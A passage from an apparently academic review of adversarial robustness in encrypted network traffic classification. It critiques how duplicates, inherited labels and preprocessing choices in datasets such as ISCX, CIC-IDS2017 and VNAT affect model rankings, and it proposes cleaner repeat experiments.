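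*When Handshakes Go Dark* attributes some of the disagreement between studies to the data. With server names removed, bytes were the most informative input for weakly encrypted malware traffic, while the packet series was most informative for strongly encrypted website traffic. A byte-based transformer that outperforms other classifiers on one dataset may therefore not do so on another, even without an attack.

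*One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 19 classifiers on traffic from a different network than the training data. The best had an accuracy of 30% to 40%, and a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier was not much less accurate. Deep models with more parameters than they needed generalised better than smaller ones. But results varied more when the same model was trained in different ways than between the best results of different models. If robustness varies as much between training runs, the apparent lack of repeated runs in the experiments by Maarouf and colleagues is a serious weakness.

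### Robustness comparisons on cleaned data

Not every fault affects every comparison. The five timing features that Maarouf and colleagues used contain no addresses, ports or payload bytes, so their classifiers cannot have identified the class from those fields. Background flows, inherited labels and copies could still have affected the results. For example, a flow with a single packet has no gaps between packets, so all such flows have the same values for these five features, whatever their class.

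Cleaning ISCX could change the ranking in either direction. Removing duplicates would probably lower KNN's accuracy more than the networks', both before and after an attack. Correcting the labels might make KNN and the decision tree more robust. Duplicates and wrong labels may also have contributed to the reversal that Maarouf and colleagues found when they split ISCX into VPN and ordinary traffic, if one part has more of either than the other.

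The experiments with sendable traffic have similar problems. Jin and Apostolaki took their application data from UTMobileNetTraffic2021, which has an accuracy limit of 93.5%, the lowest of the 15 tasks that Jerabek and colleagues examined. Many of its flows are very short, and short flows are the most likely to have identical packet sequences with conflicting labels. These conflicts may have affected the random forest's narrow lead over the multilayer perceptron.

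*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports the closest published test on corrected data, an intrusion-detection experiment in which tree-based models did better than neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The corrections could matter a great deal, because Jerabek and colleagues found that 52% of the malicious flows in the original dataset had the same packet sequence as some harmless flow. Running the same attacks on the original data would show whether the corrections changed the ranking of the models.

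A repeat of the ISCX comparison would have to keep all flows from one connection, and preferably one recording, on the same side of the split. It would also have to train each model several times and report accuracy under attack separately for test flows with and without copies. For models that receive addresses or ports, researchers could run each attack twice, once allowing changes to those fields and once not.

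Different groups would also need to share the same cleaned files, because small choices change the data. Razooqi and Pekar removed flows with fewer than 20 packets from VNAT, which left 14,617 of 51,947 flows and cut the command-and-control class by 92%. The random forest's F1 score fell by one point, the neural network's by two and the SVM's by five. When they tried to reproduce an earlier study's flows, they obtained 1,470 command-and-control flows instead of 1,675. They attribute the difference mainly to a timeout of 41 seconds instead of 40.96.

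Cleaned ISCX data may be too small for a precise comparison, since Liu and colleagues were left with 966 VPN flows. The much larger set of WireGuard captures from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics is a possible alternative. Its labels come from inside the tunnel, so no flow has to inherit the label of a whole recording. Researchers would still have to check the captures for duplicates.
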